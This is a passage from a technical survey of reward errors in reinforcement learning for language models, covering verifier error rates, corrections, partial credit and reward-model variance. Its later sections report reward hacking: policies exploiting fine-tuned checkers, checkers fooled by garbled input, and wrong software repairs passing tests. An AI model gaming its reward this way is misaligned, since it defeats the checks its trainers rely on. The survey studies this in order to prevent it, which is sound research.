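The paper illustrates this with true rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each of three bad ones. The mediocre answer starts with a probability of 50% and the best with 5%, 10% or 15%. The next table shows the calculation for the 5% case, in which the average true reward starts at 0.

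| Answer | Initial probability | Rate of change of the logit, true rewards | Rate if the oracle scores the mediocre answer −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Each bad answer | 0.15 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre answer's logit initially rises eight times as fast as the best answer's. The table below continues the calculation with the paper's step size of 0.1. Both average-reward columns use the true rewards.

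| Updates | Best answer, true rewards | Average reward | Best answer, mediocre answer scored −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.0 | 5% | 0.0 |
| 50 | 2% | 0.6 | 12% | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.7 | 59% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.8 | 95% | 0.9 |

For roughly the first 120 updates, the policy trained on the true rewards is better. After that, the policy trained on the wrong reward moves ahead and stays ahead for a very long time. Even after 10,000 updates, the policy trained on the true rewards gives the best answer a probability below 0.1%. The paper reports the same pattern with gradients estimated from samples.

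### What the theorem guarantees

The paper proves a general version for orthogonal feature vectors. Let p be the initial probability of the best answer. Training to within a fixed distance of the best reward takes time of at least order p^(−14/13) with the true rewards, but at most order 1/p if the oracle gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward. The gap grows without limit as p approaches zero.

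The theorem applies only to extreme cases. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, it requires the best answer to start with a probability below about one in a million, and the bad answers to have a total probability between 4% and 8%. The two exponents are also so close that the constants matter. If the target is within 0.1 of the best reward, the guaranteed minimum for the slow run exceeds the guaranteed maximum for the fast run only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The calculation above, which starts from 5%, suggests that the stall is more common and much longer than the theorem can show.

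The benefit also depends on what the answers have in common. If the feature vectors of the best and mediocre answers point in partly opposite directions, every gain for the mediocre answer lowers the best answer's logit, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If they overlap, as for two programs that share most of their code, gains for the mediocre answer also help the best one. Under certain conditions, training on the true rewards then takes time of only order 1/p, and a very low score for the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching the best. (The condition for this failure can hold only if the oracle scores the mediocre answer below even the bad ones.)

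The wrong score helps because it compensates for a weakness of the softmax policy gradient, which *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes as a "gravity well" around suboptimal actions. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses other errors, noise in the rewards and bias in the critic, to escape it. A better update rule can also reduce the problem without any reward error. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each term of the gradient according to the action's advantage and improbability. In an idealised limit of their method, the time to leave the neighbourhood of a suboptimal action grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. An error that is useful with the ordinary gradient may therefore be useless or harmful with another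 algorithm.

### The matching harmful error

Swapping the true rewards and the oracle's rewards in the theorem shows how an error can be harmful. Suppose the oracle gives a middling score to a bad answer that the policy often produces. The score is too low to make the bad answer optimal, so this isn't an exploitable error in the usual sense, but training can stall on it as it did on the mediocre answer. Egashira and colleagues' oracle that accepted 80% of wrong answers containing "python" may be an example, since it badly delayed learning without causing a complete collapse.

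Harmful reward errors are easy to produce in practice. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward can do harm. When a model was trained on questions about charts with a reward only for correct formatting, its reward rose 4.7-fold but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Under several reward designs, training also created new failures.

### Accurate rewards can also train slowly

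A reward model is a network that scores answers, usually trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Developers often judge it by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can still train a policy very slowly.

Training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the policy's answers to a question all get similar rewards. (This is different from the variance of the gradient estimate.) The expected gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score function, so it is small when the rewards barely vary. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the initial reward variance, so reducing v by a factor of 1,000 raises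 this minimum tenfold. Ranking accuracy doesn't capture the problem, because rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 give the same ranking as rewards of 1 and 0.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other sampled answers. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the "true" reward. One training reward ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores. It raised the true reward more slowly than learned reward models that ranked at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

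For the first couple of passes, training with one learned reward model even worked better than training with the true reward, which had a lower variance. Longer training favours a more accurate reward model, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate one and may then fall. The choice of algorithm also matters, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any compression that only rescales the rewards for a question.

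Training stalls on a mediocre answer because the reward variance falls during training, not because it starts low. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the initial variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the useful error. With the true rewards, however, the variance drops to about 0.08 after 200 updates.

### Predicting which reward model works best

If some errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should predict training results better than ranking accuracy does. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated answer still scores below the policy's average. The paper reports a test on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each trained with 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. As in Razin and colleagues' experiments, another reward model stood in for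 the true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation with the gain in true reward than ranking accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable answers, as the second kind of benign error would suggest, didn't consistently help.

The results for individual reward models show why prediction is difficult. The table gives the change in true reward after training.

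| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 86.4% | +0.28 | +0.38 | +0.24 | +2.19 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | +0.37 | +0.46 | +0.22 | +2.26 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 82.8% | +0.22 | −1.95 | +0.28 | −0.97 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.33 | +0.40 | +0.28 | +2.01 |

Of the 13 reward models, internlm2 gave OLMo the largest gain, but the smaller Llama model trained with it won fewer than 1% of comparisons with its untrained version. Internlm2's harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalize harmless errors, was almost the same for both models, at 85.4% and 85.0%, so it didn't help identify the harmful errors.

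### Partial credit

Partial credit is a deliberate reward error. If the designer wants only fully correct answers, the true reward for a half-correct answer is 0, and giving it 0.5 makes it a mediocre answer in the sense above. Whether this stalls training depends on how common half-correct answers are.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested this with GRPO on prompts that each carried two extra instructions. In one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only for following both. If the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. If it followed one much more often, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both.

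But the all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the main experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the model learned both instructions in about half the runs and neither in the rest. Learning from this reward requires sampling fully correct answers, a requirement that the exact-gradient theory doesn't account for. Each update used 1,536 answers, so if one answer in 10,000 is fully correct, only about 14% of updates contain one. The initial probabilities also don't fully determine whether partial credit works, since the model learned both instructions quickly under partial credit for some pairs with unequal probabilities.

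Partial credit is a reward error that can help a model early in training but hold it back if kept too long. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming puzzles that it had never solved in 128 attempts each, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues also tried using partial credit only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

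Partial credit can also reduce noise. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, split each instruction into a checklist of K requirements, ask a language model about each one, and use the average verdict as the reward. They compare this with a single verdict on the whole response. For a response that fails overall, the checklist is guaranteed to give the more accurate gradient estimate if

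(expected checklist score)² + 1/(4K) ≤ a

where a is the false-positive rate of the single verdict and the checklist verdicts err independently. Take four requirements and a 10% error rate on each. For a response that meets none of them, the expected score is 0.1, and the condition holds if a is at least 7%. For a response that meets three, the expected score is 0.7, and a must be at least 55%. The guarantee therefore covers hopeless responses much more easily than nearly correct ones.

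This comparison combines noise and bias. A larger batch reduces only the noise, so it weakens the case for the checklist. Training on checklist rewards still raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 percentage points.

Another problem with counting the tests passed is that the reward depends mainly on the easy tests when they are the majority. *Beyond Binary* (2026) calls this cardinality bias and corrects it by weighting the tests in a program's suite.

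### What the size of the bias leaves out

For each of three reward errors, the table gives the length of the initial gradient bias as a share of the true gradient's length.

| Reward error | Relative length of the bias | Effect of the first small step on the true reward | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards are a tenth of their true size | 90% | Small increase | Best answer, after ten times as many updates |
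| The mediocre answer scores −1 instead of 0.8 | 106% | Small decrease | Best answer, far sooner than with true rewards |
| The earlier oracle that accepts 90% of right answers and every answer with a trigger | 21% | Nearly the full increase | Wrong answer |

The smallest bias leads to the worst policy, so the direction of the bias matters as well as its size. A bias that points along the true gradient can speed up training. The useful error in the second row instead creates a bias against the true gradient, and the first updates lower the true reward slightly. Its benefit appears only later, when the policy has avoided the mediocre answer.

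Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found a similar limit in language models. They changed how strongly reward models favoured features such as headings and lists, and predicted the effects before training. Their forecast uses the covariance, across the current policy's answers to each question, between the change in reward and the quantity of interest. Over the first 30 updates, the predicted and actual rankings of the changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 for effects on a score from stronger judges, and 0.94 for effects on the gap between the training reward and that score. By update 200, the ranking by this gap had reversed for the artificial changes, although it held for real upgrades of the reward model. The same forecast would predict harm from the low score for the mediocre answer, because that error has a negative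 covariance with the true reward, and the prediction would be right for about the first 120 updates.

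## Can the bias be measured and removed?

If a trainer knows an oracle's two error rates and the errors are random, a one-line formula turns the oracle's rewards into rewards that are right on average. But the rates depend on which model's answers the oracle judges, and many real errors aren't random.

### How often do real oracles err?

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them on questions from four mathematics datasets. It used GPT-4o's verdicts as ground truth, after confirming on 1,000 answers that they closely matched human verdicts. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the checkers accepted 86% of correct answers on average, so b was about 0.14. On the difficult problems in Skywork-OR1, b rose to 0.22. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct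 answers.

More than 99% of the answers that these checkers accepted in mathematics were right, but this high precision doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate. With a false-negative rate b of 0.14 and a precision of 99%, the false-positive rate a is about 0.9% if the policy is right half the time, but about 8% if it is right 90% of the time, because the false positives then come from far fewer wrong answers.

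Many rejections have trivial causes. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), one checker rejected "f(x) = 2x" only because the model had put it in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer. A language-model judge accepted it, but the judge also gave credit for partially correct sets of solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewordings.

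The table gives both rates for five oracles. The MATH-500 figures are from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), as Gupta and Joshi report them. The figures for the three reward models are from El Mansouri and colleagues, who counted a positive score as acceptance.

| Oracle | Test set | False-positive rate a | False-negative rate b | J |
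|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (programming) | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests for MBPP accept 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejects, although inspection found about half of those programs correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The second figure measures how often an exploit exists, not how often a policy would produce one.

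Model judges' error rates can also change sharply with the input. Answers that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. An ordinary test set contains few such answers, so it would not reveal this weakness.

### Estimating the two rates

A trainer can estimate a and b by sampling answers from the current policy, having a trusted source label each one right or wrong, and comparing those labels with the oracle's.

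The estimate of a is more precise when the sample contains more wrong answers, and the estimate of b when it contains more right ones. Suppose a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and the policy is right 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 answers then contains about 100 wrong ones, which gives a standard error of 0.03 for a and 0.013 for b. The less common class, which for a strong policy is wrong answers, needs more labels.

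Labelling only the rejected answers is cheaper but doesn't give b directly. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. If the checker accepts a share q of all answers and never accepts a wrong one, and a share f of its rejections are right answers, then

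b = (1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

With f = 0.385, b is 0.20 if the checker accepts 60% of all answers and 0.61 if it accepts 20%. The same audit result can therefore come from a moderately strict checker or a very poor one.

A fixed test set can mislead even if it is large. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and made half of the reference solutions wrong by changing numbers or adding bugs. For GSM8K this gave 747 right and 747 wrong solutions. Their theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that J is within 0.108 of its true value, and the ordinary standard errors give a margin of about 0.045 for the less accurate of the two mathematics reward models. But these margins cover only sampling error. An altered number in a correct solution may be easier or harder for a reward model to detect than a mistake the policy makes, so the estimate of a could be wrong in either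 direction.

The rates also vary with the question. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% in the easiest. An average over all questions matches neither group's rate and depends on how many hard questions the test set contains. Stronger policies can also raise the error rate. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based checker accepted a smaller share of correct answers from two reasoning models than from weaker models, partly because only strong models solve the questions whose answers are hard to compare.

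Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of a fixed test set by checking answers sampled from the policy during training. On average, about 20% of these answers were false negatives.

### The backward correction

An oracle with random errors gives an answer with true reward r an average reward of a + Jr. Solving for r gives the backward correction, which replaces the oracle's reward r̂ with

corrected reward = (r̂ − a)/J

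With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. A reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The averages come out as they should:

- A right answer earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1.
- A wrong answer earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

The corrected reward is never exactly right for any single answer, but its expected gradient equals the true gradient.

The cost is variance. The next table assumes that the policy is right half the time and that both error rates are equal.

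| a and b | J | A reward of 1 becomes | A reward of 0 becomes | Variance of the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

The correction amplifies the noise along with the signal, just as dividing the learning rate by J would. The variance grows as 1/J², and the correction is undefined at J = 0.

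Natarajan and colleagues developed this correction in 2013 for supervised learning with wrong labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) extended it to reinforcement learning and to rewards with more than two levels. The paper describes the oracle's errors with a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row j and column k is the probability that the oracle reports reward k when the true reward is j. The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R is the vector of possible rewards. With two levels, the determinant of C is J.

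The matrix form could have corrected for the corruption in the earlier Sokoban test. Inverting the matrix turns the observed rewards 1, 0 and −1 into 1.33, −0.33 and −1 at 20% corruption, and into 3, −2 and −1 at 40%. At 40%, an observed 0 is penalized more than an illegal move, but each kind of move still receives its true reward on average.

Wang and colleagues also estimate the confusion matrix without trusted labels. The agent records several rewards for the same state and action, combines them into a best guess of the true reward, and counts how often individual rewards differ from that guess. With this method, PPO's average score on five Atari games improved by 84.6% when 10% of the rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. The method requires errors that vary from one observation to the next. If a rule-based checker assigns the wrong reward to an answer, it assigns the same reward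 every time, so repeated queries don't reveal the error. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the confusion matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals.

### What the correction changes under group scoring

Group scoring subtracts the mean reward of the group, which removes the constant a/J from the corrected reward. Only the division by J is left:

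corrected reward − mean corrected reward = (r̂ − mean r̂)/J

Under Dr. GRPO, a correction with one pair of rates for all questions therefore multiplies every advantage by the same number. Let η be the learning rate, β the weight of the KL penalty and k the gradient of the penalty. The corrected update is then

η(ĝ/J − βk) = (η/J)(ĝ − Jβk)

The corrected update equals the uncorrected update with a learning rate of η/J and a penalty of Jβ. With J = 0.7 and β = 0.01, the trainer could get the same update by raising the learning rate by 43% and lowering β to 0.007, without changing any reward. The correction is still mathematically valid. It compensates for the lower endpoint that random errors cause under a KL penalty by weakening the penalty relative to the reward.

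The choice of optimiser reduces the effect further. El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which cancels most of the factor 1/J. They also capped the length of the gradient. The main remaining effect is the weaker penalty. Their experiments don't include an uncorrected run with the penalty set to Jβ, which would show how much of the gain the weaker penalty explains.

Errors in estimating the rates have little effect for the same reason. A wrong value of J scales every advantage by the same factor, and a wrong value of a affects the update only through J.

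The correction can remove more of the bias if the trainer knows separate rates for different kinds of question. In the earlier example of a checker with J = 0.9 on arithmetic and J = 0.3 on geometry, dividing each subject's rewards by its own J restores the proper balance. Dividing both by an average J of 0.6 leaves arithmetic with three times the weight of geometry. El Mansouri and colleagues derive their method for rates that can vary by question, but their experiments use a single pair of rates, and they leave finer estimates for future work.

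GRPO needs an extra step. Its division by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1/J as well, so corrected and uncorrected rewards give identical advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. They calculate the variance of the corrected rewards in the group and subtract the part that comes from the oracle's errors:

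estimated true variance = Var(corrected reward) − [m b(1 − b) + (1 − m) a(1 − a)]/J²

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. For a large group with half the answers right, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, this gives 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, which is correct. Unlike the correction for Dr. GRPO, this one can change the direction of the total gradient, because it restores the extra weight that GRPO gives to very easy and very hard questions.

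The variance estimate is very noisy in small groups, and the experiments used groups of five answers. The true variance of a 0-or-1 reward always lies between 0 and 0.25, but with a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the estimate is 0 if the oracle accepts one of the five answers, 0.89 if it accepts two and −0.67 if it accepts four. The algorithm replaces estimates that are too low with a small positive number and then divides by its square root, which can make the advantages very large.

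### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues also derive the backward correction, along with a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. The forward correction reweights the score functions so that the expected update points along the true gradient, without trying to recover the true reward.

One choice of weights with this property is b for an accepted answer and −(1 − b) for a rejected one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, these are 0.2 and −0.8:

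- A right answer gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.
- A wrong answer gets an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J.

The average weight is J(r − 1). The constant −J adds nothing to the expected gradient, so the expected update is Jg. The false-positive rate affects only the length of this update, so the trainer doesn't need to know the rate. The method also doesn't divide by J, so the variance stays limited when J is small.

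But with random errors, the uncorrected gradient is also Jg. The weights b and −(1 − b) are the oracle's reward minus the constant 1 − b, so in a plain policy gradient they act as a baseline and change only the variance. Subtracting a group mean afterwards would cancel this constant, which is why Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections come after the group normalisation. Any benefit must come from the variance or from interactions with the rest of the algorithm, because the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction.

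Cai and colleagues estimate b during training with an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. The share of successful appeals gives f in the formula above only if the small model is accurate. Huang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and found that it had an average precision of 0.68 and recognised 49% of the right ones. Used this way, that model would accept 0.49/0.68 = 72% as many appeals as it should, so the estimate of b would be too low.

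### Results of the corrections

In experiments on mathematical reasoning, Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable at higher error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on the format of the answer, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. The derivation doesn't cover this result, because such errors are systematic. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were much smaller, at 1.2 to 2.8 points.

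El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with artificial errors at known rates, and then with real reward models using estimated error rates. The table shows some of their Dr. GRPO results, measured as accuracy against the true answers or tests.

| Model and task | Source of the errors | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
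| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Random flips | 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | Random flips | 0.3 | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

The largest gains with estimated rates were 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The corrected run did better in all 22 Dr. GRPO comparisons of full training runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

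The size of the gains is harder to explain. At J = 0.7, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, 5.3 points more than the same model trained with correct rewards. Removing the bias can by itself at best match training with correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but for Dr. GRPO it only rescales the advantages. Lowering an already small KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.007 also seems unlikely to add 11 points.

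Chance variation between runs probably accounts for part of the gain from correction. In the GRPO experiments, one set of runs used the corrected rewards without the adjusted standard deviation, which should give the same advantages as no correction. Yet when Qwen3-0.6B trained on the Llama-based reward model, it scored 76.5% without correction and 72.8% with this version. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but their own argument implies that the two runs should differ only by chance or because of software details. The full correction reached 79.1%, and its 2.7-point gain over the uncorrected run is smaller than the unexplained drop.

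### Labels that follow the model's own errors

Both corrections assume random errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on systematic errors. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems where half the answer keys were wrong answers the model itself had given, and they gave the correction the true error rates. Neither the correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct keys.

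The earlier example of a wrong key suggests why. J is 1 on a question with a correct key and −0.6 on a question whose wrong key matches 60% of the model's wrong answers. If half of the keys are wrong in this way, the average J is 0.2, and dividing every reward by 0.2 makes the harmful and useful updates alike five times as large. To reverse the harmful updates, the trainer would have to know which keys are wrong, and could then correct or remove those keys instead.

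Real annotation errors gave a similar result. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected the 372 that contained errors. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained with ordinary GRPO on the original labels than on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, models trained on the original labels still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected labels, and one did significantly worse than it had with ordinary GRPO.

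Correcting labels by hand is expensive, but it removes errors that an average error rate doesn't capture. Gupta and Joshi found that, of the remedies they surveyed, only rechecking the labels worked against wrong answer keys. Neither the forward nor the backward correction had been tested against an exploitable false positive.

### A second checker for rejected answers

Since rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, a trainer can keep their acceptances and send only the rejected answers to a language model. Suppose this second checker wrongly accepts a share a₂ of the wrong answers it receives and wrongly rejects a share b₂ of the right ones. The combined rates are

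a′ = a + (1 − a)a₂ and b′ = b b₂

The combination has a higher J only if b(1 − b₂) is greater than (1 − a)a₂. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker has a = 0 and b = 0.104. If a second checker recovers half of its false negatives and accepts 1% of wrong answers, J rises from 0.896 to 0.938. If the second checker accepts 5% instead, J rises only to 0.898, and the trainer has replaced harmless rejections with false positives that the policy might learn to exploit.

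Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with such a combination, using an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with the rule-based checker alone and 41.0% before training. The second checker added 25.7% to the training time, but training for longer with the rule-based checker alone did not reach the same accuracy. On science questions, where the rule-based checker rejected more than half of the right answers, the combination gained 3.6 points. The formula predicts a larger gain on these questions because there are more false negatives to recover.

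Xu and colleagues trained a small model for this task. According to Gupta and Joshi, it has 1.5 billion parameters, adds 6% to the time per update and raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but its false-positive rate is unreported. Accuracy rises partly because more questions contribute to the update. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked every answer in the group wrong for 50% of the questions, compared with 35% when a language model labeled the answers.

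### Why higher offline accuracy often buys little

A more accurate oracle doesn't always train a better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a trained checker that classifies answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. The policy had learned to put its answers in the box that Math-Verify expects, which prevented some of Math-Verify's false negatives. A test set of answers in varied formats still counts those errors against Math-Verify, even though the policy no longer causes them.

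Fine-tuning a checker can even make it worse as a reward. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their second checker on examples of verification. Its average precision on answers that the rule-based checker had rejected rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of right answers it recognised among them rose from 49% to 62%. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6% at its best, 1.7 points lower than with the untuned version. The policy had found patterns that the fine-tuned checker accepted regardless of the answer, and after about 450 updates the training reward rose and diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts.

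Huang and colleagues then attacked several checkers with nonsense, such as empty characters and garbled text. Checkers that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Checkers that give only a verdict were much more robust, and training with one of them showed no exploitation. This test measures a weakness that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal.

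Large differences in accuracy do matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On MBPP, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model as the checker and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

A trainer can also repair the defects that a policy exploits. In another study from the survey, researchers searched for inputs that a judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But a new search found inputs that the repaired judges accepted in 8.75% to 31% of cases, so a policy trained for longer might find them too.
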